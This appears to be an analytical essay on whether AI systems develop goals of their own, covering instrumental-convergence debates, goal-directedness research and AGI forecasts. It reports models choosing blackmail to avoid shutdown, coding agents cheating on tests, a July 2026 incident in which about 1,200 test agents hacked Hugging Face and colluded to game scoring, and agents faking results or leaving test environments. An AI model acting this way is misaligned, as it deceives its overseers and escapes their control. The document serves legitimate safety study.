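In 2025 a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares tried to find the exact point at which the argument breaks. The critic imagined an AI system that builds football stadiums and considered the following chain of reasoning:

1. Building a stadium takes planning, negotiation and recovery from setbacks.
2. A system that does all this is goal-directed.
3. Goal-directed systems in general try to get rid of anyone who could stop them.
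4. So the stadium builder will probably try to get rid of anyone who could stop it.

The critic accepts the first two steps. But building stadiums doesn't require the system to eliminate people, and human builders do it without eliminating anyone. The conclusion follows only if we ignore the system's purpose and treat it as a typical member of a much larger class.

The same mistake would lead you to conclude that a stranger probably has more than a million children. The number of children she has is a non-negative whole number that fits into 32 bits of computer memory, and more than 99.9% of such numbers are above a million. Both statements are true, but the reasoning leaves out the fact that we are counting children.

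A short derivation shows when this kind of reasoning can go badly wrong. Let X mean that a system builds stadiums, Y that it is goal-directed, and A that it tries to get rid of anyone who could stop it. X implies Y. P(A|Y) is the probability of A among all goal-directed systems.

1. The goal-directed systems that don't do A include the stadium builders that don't do A, so 1 − P(A|Y) ≥ P(X|Y) × (1 − P(A|X)).
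2. Dividing both sides gives P(X|Y) ≤ (1 − P(A|Y)) ÷ (1 − P(A|X)), as long as P(A|X) is below 1.

Suppose 95% of goal-directed systems do A, but only 50% of stadium builders do. Then P(X|Y), the share of goal-directed systems that are stadium builders, is at most 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. Out of 1,000 goal-directed systems, 50 don't do A. Half of the stadium builders must be among those 50, so at most 100 of the 1,000 systems can be stadium builders.

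A commenter used this result to argue against the critic, saying that the general conclusion can mislead us about systems that do long projects only if they are rare among goal-directed systems, and surely they are the standard example. The critic answered that they may be rare, depending on how we count, because useful building projects are a tiny share of all the goals we could conceivably give a machine.

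If we count only systems that companies are likely to build, the commenter has a point, but then the 95% is in doubt. Suppose stadium builders and similar systems make up 60% of that class and half of them do A. Even if every other system did A, the total would be only 0.6 × 50% + 40% = 70%. Anyone claiming 95% for that class therefore has to examine the builders first. So the bound supports the critic more than the commenter, because either way the general claim can't replace examining the systems in question.

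Other replies were harder to dismiss:

- **Open-ended goals.** A stadium has an opening day, after which the job is over. A system that had to run the stadium for the highest possible income would never be finished, and more control over the economy would always help. The critic objected that this describes a system by a goal when the example described it only by what it does. That is fair as a point of logic. But shareholders already give companies goals of this sort, and they may well give them to AI systems.
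- **Imperfect training.** Developers can't order a stadium builder from a catalogue. They train a system until it looks like one, and a system that cares about something slightly different could look the same. The critic thought developers could combine many narrow systems, each working close to the conditions in which people had tested it, or train one system in a detailed simulation and watch what it did there.

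Simulation seems a reasonable way to train a machine to build stadiums, because people have built thousands of them. It is a poor way to train one for a project like Benz's, because nobody in 1885 could have simulated a country full of motor cars accurately enough.

The critic also allowed that goal-directed habits might spread as systems become more capable, so that a builder acts like an agent in general, even where the job doesn't need it. The evidence for this in 2025 was thin. In experiments at Anthropic, language models often chose blackmail or worse in invented situations where people were about to shut them down, and newer models seemed to do so more. But the models had been told to put their goal above everything else, so this is weak evidence that they would develop such habits on their own. Coding models also cheated on tests they couldn't pass, which looks like wanting to pass,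 but a system that wanted this very much might also have tried other things, such as talking its users into easier tasks.

### Large projects without a single agent

The dispute so far assumes that one system does the whole project. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, denies that a large project needs such a system at all. He uses design engineering as an example and divides it among several services:

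- One service talks with the clients and turns their wishes into rough concepts.
- Another turns the concepts into technical specifications.
- A third proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications.
- A library stores good designs for later projects.

Other services develop and improve these. No service has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Drexler points out that human engineers organise their work in much the same way, as the departments that designed Simon's battleship did. People remain in charge of the large choices, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options for people to choose from.

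Drexler also shows how a small change in what developers optimise can keep an AI adviser from pursuing goals. Suppose the adviser can recommend one of two plans (the figures are invented).

| Plan | Benefit if the client follows it | Chance that the client follows it | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but unwelcome | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Flattering | 60 | 90% | 54 |

If developers train the adviser to produce the best results in the world, it should recommend the flattering plan, and it has a reason to learn how to manipulate clients. If they train it to produce the best results *supposing the client follows the advice*, it should recommend the accurate plan, since 100 is more than 60. The chance that the client accepts the plan no longer matters, so the adviser gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler adds that competition may undermine this, because customers may prefer an adviser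 that flatters them.

He rejects the last step of the scaling claim. He thinks a system can use curiosity and imagination to learn any number of bounded tasks and still not acquire anything like a person's life goals. He suspects that people expect otherwise because the intelligent beings they know are products of evolution. This is a plausible explanation of why people might hold the opposite view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

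Developers now use one language model both to translate and to plan vehicle routes, so part of Drexler's proposal is out of date. He expected strong optimisation to keep systems narrow, as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, and he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. The Bun port had the structure he described, with separate translators, reviewers and testers and a person in charge, but each worker was a copy of the same general model, kept in its role by its instructions rather than by any limit on its abilities.

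Drexler concedes that people could assemble services into an agent, and that troublesome agents could emerge without anyone intending it, since evolution once produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. His case is therefore strong evidence that large projects don't require a system with goals of its own, but much weaker evidence of what companies will build.

### How goal-directed is goal-directed?

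Both sides of the dispute use the term "goal-directed", which may mean several things. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts looks for gaps in the case for AI risk. She starts from the strictest meaning, which is maximising a utility function. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, and a utility maximiser always does whatever it expects to lead to the highest number. Such a system would have a reason to seize almost any resource that might help.

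No physical system can do all the necessary calculation, so every real agent falls short of this. Grace calls these agents *pseudo-agents* and places them on a rough spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is near one end, followed by a somewhat better one that also opens and closes the windows. Far along the spectrum, a system whose only goal was to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit would rebuild the house, pay for research and set up a mining empire.

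A system could be useful and still be much like a thermostat. Grace imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would tidy the house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to get a tidy house, and it would have no tendency to turn into a more consistent agent.

Soares would probably reply that a robot like this fails as soon as the house changes in a way its reflexes don't cover, and that a project such as building the first car consists largely of such changes. That seems right about pure reflexes, but a system can be good at finding new routes to a goal without taking every route that would work. Employees routinely solve new problems without committing crimes to meet their targets, and Grace remarks that employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.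 Companies that buy AI have the same reason to stop well short of the far end of the spectrum, at least when the harm would fall on them.

Grace gives an example of an agent that repairs one of its preferences and remains exactly as inconsistent as before. The agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them the same. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace uses the example against a common counter-argument, that inconsistent agents will become consistent because inconsistency wastes effort. Grace doesn't know how common such cases are, and suspects that most repairs would help.

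An older, stronger objection is that a program's goal cannot reach beyond the problem people defined for it. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 article from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that a chess program's "goal" of winning means nothing outside the game. That is true of chess programs, and it was true of AlphaGo. But the article allows that a program whose possible actions extend beyond the game could find tactics such as acquiring more computers or threatening its opponent. An agent with a computer, a network connection and a language model's knowledge of the world is such a program, so the objection no longer applies to the systems that matter most.

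### What training selects

Soares says that training may produce the wrong target, and Drexler says that it need not produce a lasting target at all. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, approach the question by treating training as a form of selection. Training strengthens whatever led to well-scored behaviour, and quite different motivations can lead to the same behaviour. Take a model that learns to program on thousands of tasks, each scored by an automatic test:

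| What the system cares about | In ordinary training | When it can fool the test |
|---|---|---|
| Code that works | High score | Writes working code and perhaps reports the fault |
| A high score | High score | Fools the test |
| Something remote, which it can reach only if people keep using it | High score | Does whatever will look best to the people in charge |
| Nothing overall, because it has only a set of habits | High score | Depends on which habits the situation sets off |

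If the test is sound, we can't distinguish these four kinds of system by their scores. Soares's argument gives some reason to expect fewer systems of the last kind as tasks get longer, because isolated habits fail when plans fail, but it gives no reason to favor any one of the other three.

A standing purpose of the remote kind is harder to account for than the first two, because training never directly rewards a system for caring about next year if every training task ends within a few days. Such a purpose could still arise as a by-product, as Soares expects, and would then survive because it didn't lower the scores. Developers can make matters worse by penalising only the cheating they catch, since that also rewards cheating they don't notice.

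### Could a general AI change its final goal?

Many writers on AI risk expect that a system that acquired a final goal would keep it forever. They reason that a rational agent judges every action by its final goal, and that giving up the goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent will never choose to give it up, however much it learns. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the *finality argument*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration is an AI with the goal of making paper clips that becomes extremely intelligent, keeps that goal, and turns the universe into paper clips.

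People sometimes change what they live for. Defenders of the argument attribute this to the confusion that evolution left in human minds, and say that a properly designed machine needn't share it. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig grants that this reply has some force. His main objection is that an agent's goals aren't separate from its understanding of the world, and he argues for this in two ways.

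The first concerns what a goal means. Once an AI has used up all the paper and all the people, it isn't clear that the bent wires it makes are still paper clips. More precise wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. If someone had left us the goal of collecting the aether, the substance physicists once thought carried light, we would have to drop it or work out what its author would have wanted. An AI that learns a great deal will face such choices too, and nobody can predict what it will choose. Benz's aim shifted a little in this way, from a horseless carriage to a vehicle designed as a single machine.

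Totschnig's second argument, about whether a goal is valid, is that a general AI would understand that goals need reasons and would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but it seems weaker than the first. Someone can understand that nothing important depends on a game of chess and still play to win. Totschnig must also assume that an agent will stop caring about a goal when it recognises that there is no reason for it, and a machine might not.

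Totschnig contrasts such an AI with a self-driving car, which can't learn about anything except road traffic and so can't change how it understands its destination. The contrast is less sharp now that driving software draws on general models. Waymo's cars get some of their knowledge of the world from Gemini, but they still don't assess whether a trip is worth making, because driving doesn't require it. Knowledge of the world allows a system to change its goal, but isn't enough to make it do so.

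If Totschnig is even partly right, the picture of a machine that pursues a fixed end forever is too simple. That doesn't make the machine safer. He concludes that we needn't fear a paper-clip maximiser, but also that we can't hope a powerful AI will stay loyal just because somebody gave it a loyal goal.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems took large unauthorised actions, including breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This is the best-documented case so far of agents persistently pursuing a goal in the real world against the wishes of the people in charge.

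The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Mother Jones likewise describes the attack as part of their research into the scoring system.

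On that account, the agents were pursuing an instrumental goal beyond the task it was meant to serve. OpenAI had set problems, some of them impossible, and a program scored the results. A high score stood in for solving the problem, and knowing how the scoring worked was a means to a high score. This explanation doesn't require the agents to have had any aim before the evaluation or to have kept one after it. Their behavior fits Soares's first four steps very well, since they tried something else when they met obstacles that would have stopped an ordinary program. It also counts against the hope that coding models have only a narrow desire to pass tests.

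Score-seeking fits Christiano's distinction less neatly. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for instance by faking results or leaving their test environments. Suppose that some models pursue the score in whatever task they get, even when their users want the work done properly. A new prompt would then change which score they pursue, but they would still pursue one. This disposition would persist across tasks, prompts and users, as a standing purpose does, although its specific goal would depend on the task. It could also be just a strong habit from training on scored tasks.

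The agents' cooperation raises another difficulty. Some wrote about "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". One wrote "We should obey collective", hesitated, and then agreed to an experiment that would make its own attempt fail. An agent that wanted only its own high score would have refused. Perhaps the agents had come to share a goal that none of them held alone, or perhaps they were drawing on the many human stories about loyalty to a group. Drexler had argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, but he was thinking mostly of varied systems with fixed roles. Cooperation was much easier for these 1,200 similar agents, and companies now routinely run similar agents in large numbers.

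We should hold the judgement about motive loosely. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a six-day inquiry on OpenAI's premises. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, because reading the records by hand would have taken far too long. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the inquiry to one week of an incident that lasted two months. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the newspaper that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. If the agents had written down a respectable motive and acted on a different one, this method might well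 have missed the real one.

METR had already asked for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them, and wanted outside researchers to be able to run the models and study the training data. Those researchers could then repeat the evaluation in a sealed simulation, changing one thing at a time. They could explain the scoring fully to some agents at the start, and if those agents lost interest in it, their curiosity was probably instrumental. They could promise other agents full marks whatever they did, and any that still probed the scoring would seem to be interested in it for its own sake.

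### Measuring goals

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness under calmer conditions, defining it as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. The researchers first measure how well a model does the parts of a task, then compare its score on the whole task with the score those abilities should allow. If a model's skill at the parts suggests a score of 90 and it gets 60, it has left a third of its ability unused. One task is to estimate a quantity from imprecise measurements, and a more goal-directed model takes more of them.

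This measure separates trying from ability, which ordinary benchmarks mix together. It could also help show whether the research agents that submitted weak papers with more than half of their credit unspent failed to use abilities they had. A high score would show that a model works hard at the tasks people give it. Soares and Christiano would both expect that of a good agent, so the score can't settle their disagreement.

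Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the question of whether a means can turn into an end. They had a small open model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B, walk through simple mazes on a grid. In the first version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time. The researchers then changed the mazes so that the key was useless:

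- With the door gone, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When it made a move that wasn't the best one, it moved towards the key 75% of the time.
- In mazes with two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. If the key had made no difference, we'd expect something nearer half.
- The model reached the exit in 71.4% of the two-path mazes with a key and in 75.5% of the same mazes without one.

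So the key attracted the model a little even when it served no purpose. Fetching a key is useful in nearly every game and story that contains one, so the model probably learned a habit of doing it without checking whether the key was useful. This resembles, on a tiny scale, Soares's account of how evolution left humans with tastes that outlived their use. But the pull was very weak, and it fits Grace's robot with its reflexes at least as well as a machine with wants.

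Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity, because a model may fail at a goal it has, or act well for the wrong reasons. They could read off a rough map of the maze, including the position of the exit, as well as several planned moves, and the model's actions mostly agreed with these. Such methods might one day reveal an aim that an agent doesn't write down, but for now they recover a position on a small grid, which is far simpler than a motive. In July, the goals were vague and several agents interacted. As Arghal and colleagues summarise it, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures break down under either condition.

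None of these tests measures whether a preference stays the same across unrelated tasks, prompts and users, as a standing purpose would. Researchers could test this by giving a model many different jobs and adding the same side opportunity to each, such as a chance to save notes for later copies of itself, that would slightly lower its score on the job. They would vary the wording, the user and the instructions, and in some runs tell the model that the opportunity was worthless. If a model gave up 5% of its score to take the opportunity on spreadsheets, mazes and travel bookings, and kept doing so after users told it to stop, it would be hard to describe its behaviour without saying it had a purpose of its own. If the behaviour disappeared when the wording changed, it was probably closer to the habit of picking up keys.

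## What the distinction does to forecasts

The best-known forecasts of general AI are about the work AI will be able to do, and none gives a date for a system with standing purposes. They differ a lot on whether that work includes deciding what is worth doing. jdinkla's list of AI predictions attributes much of the spread in dates to such differences in meaning, not to disagreement about the evidence.

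### What each forecast is about

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can enter predictions, and each question has fixed tests. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person. It also has to do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous pronouns, and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" has to pass a harder Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed model car from the instructions. Even assembling the car is a bounded task, because the manufacturer has already chosen the car, supplied the parts and printed the steps.

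In July 2026 the Metaculus community's forecast was August 2028 for the first question, on weakly general AI, and October 2032 for the second. According to jdinkla, the first forecast had been October 2027 in December 2025, so it became ten months later while the models were improving quickly. Perhaps forecasters doubted that anyone would soon run these particular tests.

In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked when every occupation could be fully automated. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the median answers as 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Respondents may have thought of a job as more than a set of tasks, since somebody also has to decide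 which tasks need doing. But their answers also changed a great deal with the form of the question, so the gap is only weak evidence for that explanation.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. Its definition of AGI, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), has two parts:

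- In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human work.

Under the 90% threshold, an accountant's choice of what to work on might fall within the tenth of the job that the system doesn't have to do. But "every occupation" includes research directors and company founders, for whom such choices are a large part of the work. A footnote in the same post instead describes a system that beats the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which it might do without being any good at founding companies.

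The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. For superforecasters the figures were 80% and 2047. People often quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but 80% × 50% is only 40%. (Combining medians like this is rough, because they may come from different people.)

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, separates programming from deciding what to research. Its milestones include:

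- An *automated coder* can replace the entire programming staff of a company that is trying to build AGI.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* also matches the company's best researcher at *research taste*, which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
- A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In practice, AI Futures Project takes this to mean that it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

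In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave mid-2032 as his median date for the automated coder, with a 10% chance that it arrives by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085. He gave a 60% chance that superintelligence follows within three years. The group has since moved its dates earlier.

| Forecast | Does the system have to choose what to work on? | Median date |
|---|---|---|
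| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | August 2028 |
| Automated coder (AI Futures) | Very little, since people can set the research agenda | Mid-2032, as of December 2025 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | No | October 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Yes, if "every task" includes it | 2047 |
| AGI (FRI) | Yes in many jobs | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
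| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Yes in every job that involves it | 2116 |

The superhuman AI researcher would come somewhere after the automated coder. It has to choose what to work on, but only within AI research, and the company has already set the goal of better AI. A system could reach every milestone in the table on behalf of its users without having any purposes of its own.

The dates tend to be later where the system has to choose more, but different people gave them in different years, so a comparison within the FRI panel is more useful. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, twenty years before the median date for AGI. These experts evidently think a lot remains to be done after AI can handle a day's programming, though the remaining work could include extending AI to other occupations, lowering costs and improving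 reliability, as well as getting it to choose goals.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The eight-hour question refers to a benchmark run by METR. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. It is not how long the model works, which is usually much less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

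1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the rest.
3. A model makes six attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts that cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
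5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve is a *logistic* curve, which falls smoothly from nearly certain success to nearly certain failure:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance falls. METR (2026) rearranges this to give the horizon for any success rate p:

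horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the first figure were exactly 16 hours, β would be about 0.84, and the curve would imply these horizons:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
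| 99.9% | 16 seconds |

METR doesn't publish horizons above 80%, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. The last three rows therefore come only from the curve, but they show how misleading it would be to say that this model "can do 16-hour tasks". METR also warns that a 50% success rate doesn't mean the model has an even chance at every task. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

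### The latest values and what they leave out

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, states that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

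The highest estimates are uncertain because a benchmark needs tasks that models fail, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Cheating also inflates the results for long tasks. Reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*, 2026).

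Adding harder tasks can solve the problem of the upper limit, but it doesn't change the kind of work METR measures. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's warning that automatic scoring tends to reduce open-endedness and the need for "sensible value judgments". Lee points out that in ordinary work the goal may change during a project, and people may still disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Benz's car project was open-ended, required value judgments and had both of the features Lee describes.

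The November update therefore includes work that a program can't easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for the best models of a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

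### From two days' work to a whole car

Suppose the 50% horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months. A project that takes one person two working years, or 4,000 hours, is 250 times as long. Eight doublings multiply the horizon by 256, so it would reach 4,000 hours after 32 months, in January 2029.

Now suppose developing a new car takes 4 million hours (an invented figure), or 500 people working for four years. That is 250,000 times as long as 16 hours, or just under 18 doublings. The horizon would reach it after six years, in May 2032.

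| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to 4,000 hours | Time to 4 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 4 months | 32 months | 6 years |
| 40 hours at 50% success | 3.6 months | 24 months | 5 years |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 4 months | 41 months | 6.8 years |
| 16 hours at 50% success | 7 months | 56 months | 10.5 years |

The second row starts in November 2026, with the reported horizon of a working week. The third shows that requiring 80% reliability adds less than a year, as long as both horizons grow at the same rate. The doubling time matters more. Before 2026, METR estimated it at about seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing spending and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. The reported doubling time of 3.6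 months shows no sign of this slowdown yet.

But even if the trend holds, the calculation is little help in predicting when an AI system could do what Benz did, because it relies on three further assumptions.

METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. A car programme can be only partly split. One team can design the seats while another works on the brakes, but they have to agree on the weight and the cost. If teams of agents can divide the work, the time horizon may not need to reach anything like 4 million hours.

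Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to using human labour hours to measure difficulty. The port of Bun gives him some support. Sumner estimated that it would take human engineers about 6,000 hours, so by that measure a model with a horizon of 16 hours should have been almost three years away from managing it. But the work was easy to split up and test, and copies of Claude finished it in 11 days. Measuring by time can also make a hard task look easy. A manager might take an afternoon to decide which car to build, and the decision could ruin the company four years later.

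METR tasks come with instructions, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a task was worth doing. We might therefore be able to use the calculation to estimate when an AI system could develop a car that a board has approved, but not when it could do the board's job of deciding whether a project is worth doing.

### If choosing the goal is a separate component

Suppose the success of a project depends on two things:

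chance of a worthwhile result = chance of choosing a good goal × chance of carrying it out

If a system chooses a worthwhile project 20% of the time and completes half of its projects, it gets a worthwhile result 10% of the time. Longer time horizons can raise the completion rate to 100%, but the rate of worthwhile results can't exceed 20% unless the system chooses better. If a person chooses the goal instead, this limit disappears and extrapolating from time horizons is more useful.

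A 20% success rate may be good enough when projects are cheap. A company that runs ten independent projects at that rate has an 89% chance that at least one is worthwhile, but it still has to recognise which one. It couldn't afford to run ten projects if each meant developing a car.

How much the distinction changes a forecast date depends on whether the two abilities improve together. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of being able to carry out a car programme by May 2032, and a 50% chance of being able to choose one well by then. If the two are unrelated, the chance of having both is 25%. If they come from the same underlying progress, it could be as high as 50%. The scaling claim assumes something close to the second case.

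METR's evaluation-design results slightly support that assumption, since models got better at designing evaluations in the same year that their time horizons grew. But designing an evaluation is only a small part of choosing a project. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgement.

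### Self-driving as a precedent

In the 2010s several companies announced when cars would drive themselves, and most of them were too optimistic.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: a car for ride services with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
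| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a drive from Los Angeles to New York without human control by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's modest prediction came true about three years late, even counting only one part of Arizona. The predictions of large numbers and unrestricted driving were much further off. The difference matters for general AI, because a system may be able to do something in favourable conditions years before it can do the same thing almost anywhere.

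Andrej Karpathy, who led the work on self-driving software at Tesla, explained the delays in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first "nine" of reliability, he said, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. He estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

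METR's curve implies something similar. In the example above, each extra nine of reliability shortens the time horizon by a factor of 15 to 17. Regaining the old length takes about four doublings, or 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months. A company that needs three more nines before it can release a system would wait about four years, even if the trend never slowed. This assumes that the horizon grows equally fast at every level of reliability, which may not be true outside the benchmark.

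Whether general AI will face the same delays as self-driving cars depends partly on how much harm its mistakes do. Programmers already use agents that often fail, because they can throw away a bad result. A commenter on Marcus's post *Misplaced panic over AI progress* estimates that unattended commercial use needs 95% to 99.9% reliability, but describes 50% as transformative where a person checks everything. That explains how AI could spread quickly through research and programming even though self-driving taxis took a decade longer than people expected. But Karpathy thinks the comparison with driving also holds for serious software, where a single mistake can expose the private data of millions of people.

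Long projects need reliability too, but an agent can often repair an error that it catches, whereas a car can't take back a collision.

Nobody expects company founders to choose the right project 99.9% of the time, and investors routinely accept that most of the companies they back will fail. An AI system that chose projects as badly as a typical founder might still be useful, so improving reliability from 99% to 99.9% and beyond seems a poor model for progress here. We also can't use self-driving cars to estimate how long it will take to automate goal-setting, because the passenger has always supplied the destination. Their history does show that even a bounded task can take far longer to automate than the people working on it expect.

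People also choose driverless cars as a precedent because the predictions about them were too optimistic, but other forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. In the spring of 2026, the median expert in FRI's survey expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview nearly reached that on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

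### The argument about research judgement

Forecasters disagree most about what happens after AI can do nearly all the programming. The AI Futures Project expects research taste to become the main source of further progress. Automated coders make experiments quicker to set up, but a company has a limited number of chips to run them on. A system with better taste gets more out of each experiment. This helps produce a better system, which may in turn have better taste.

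This cycle accelerates only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Let b be the length of each doubling of AI's effect on research speed, divided by the length of the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| b | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4, 12.4 | about 45 months |
| 0.7 | 6, 4.2, 2.9, 2.1, 1.4 | about 17 months |

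If b were 0.7, any number of doublings would fit into 20 months, until the systems approached some limit on intelligence. In the AI Futures Project's median case, b is about 1.2, so better taste would not cause an explosion by itself. In 38% of its simulations, b is below 1, which is low enough for that to happen. These figures leave out growth in computing power and further improvements in programming, both of which would speed up progress.

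The weak point is the estimate of how quickly research taste improves. The group has no long record of AI research taste, so it looks at how fast AI systems went from ordinary to the best human performance on other measures. That may work if taste is a skill like the others, but past progress could be a poor guide if taste requires something current systems lack, such as a way to keep learning from years of experience. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project names continual learning and learning from little data as the two most plausible limits of current methods, though he doubts that companies need to solve either before AI can greatly speed up their research.

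The dates are also very sensitive to a more basic assumption about how quickly the doublings themselves speed up. Changing it can move the group's automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The METR model avoids that problem but doesn't separate taste from programming, so it can reach 2032 only by assuming that AI will acquire judgement along with everything else.

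Evidence from Anthropic suggests that research can accelerate while people still supply much of the judgement. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Staff told METR that most of this came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

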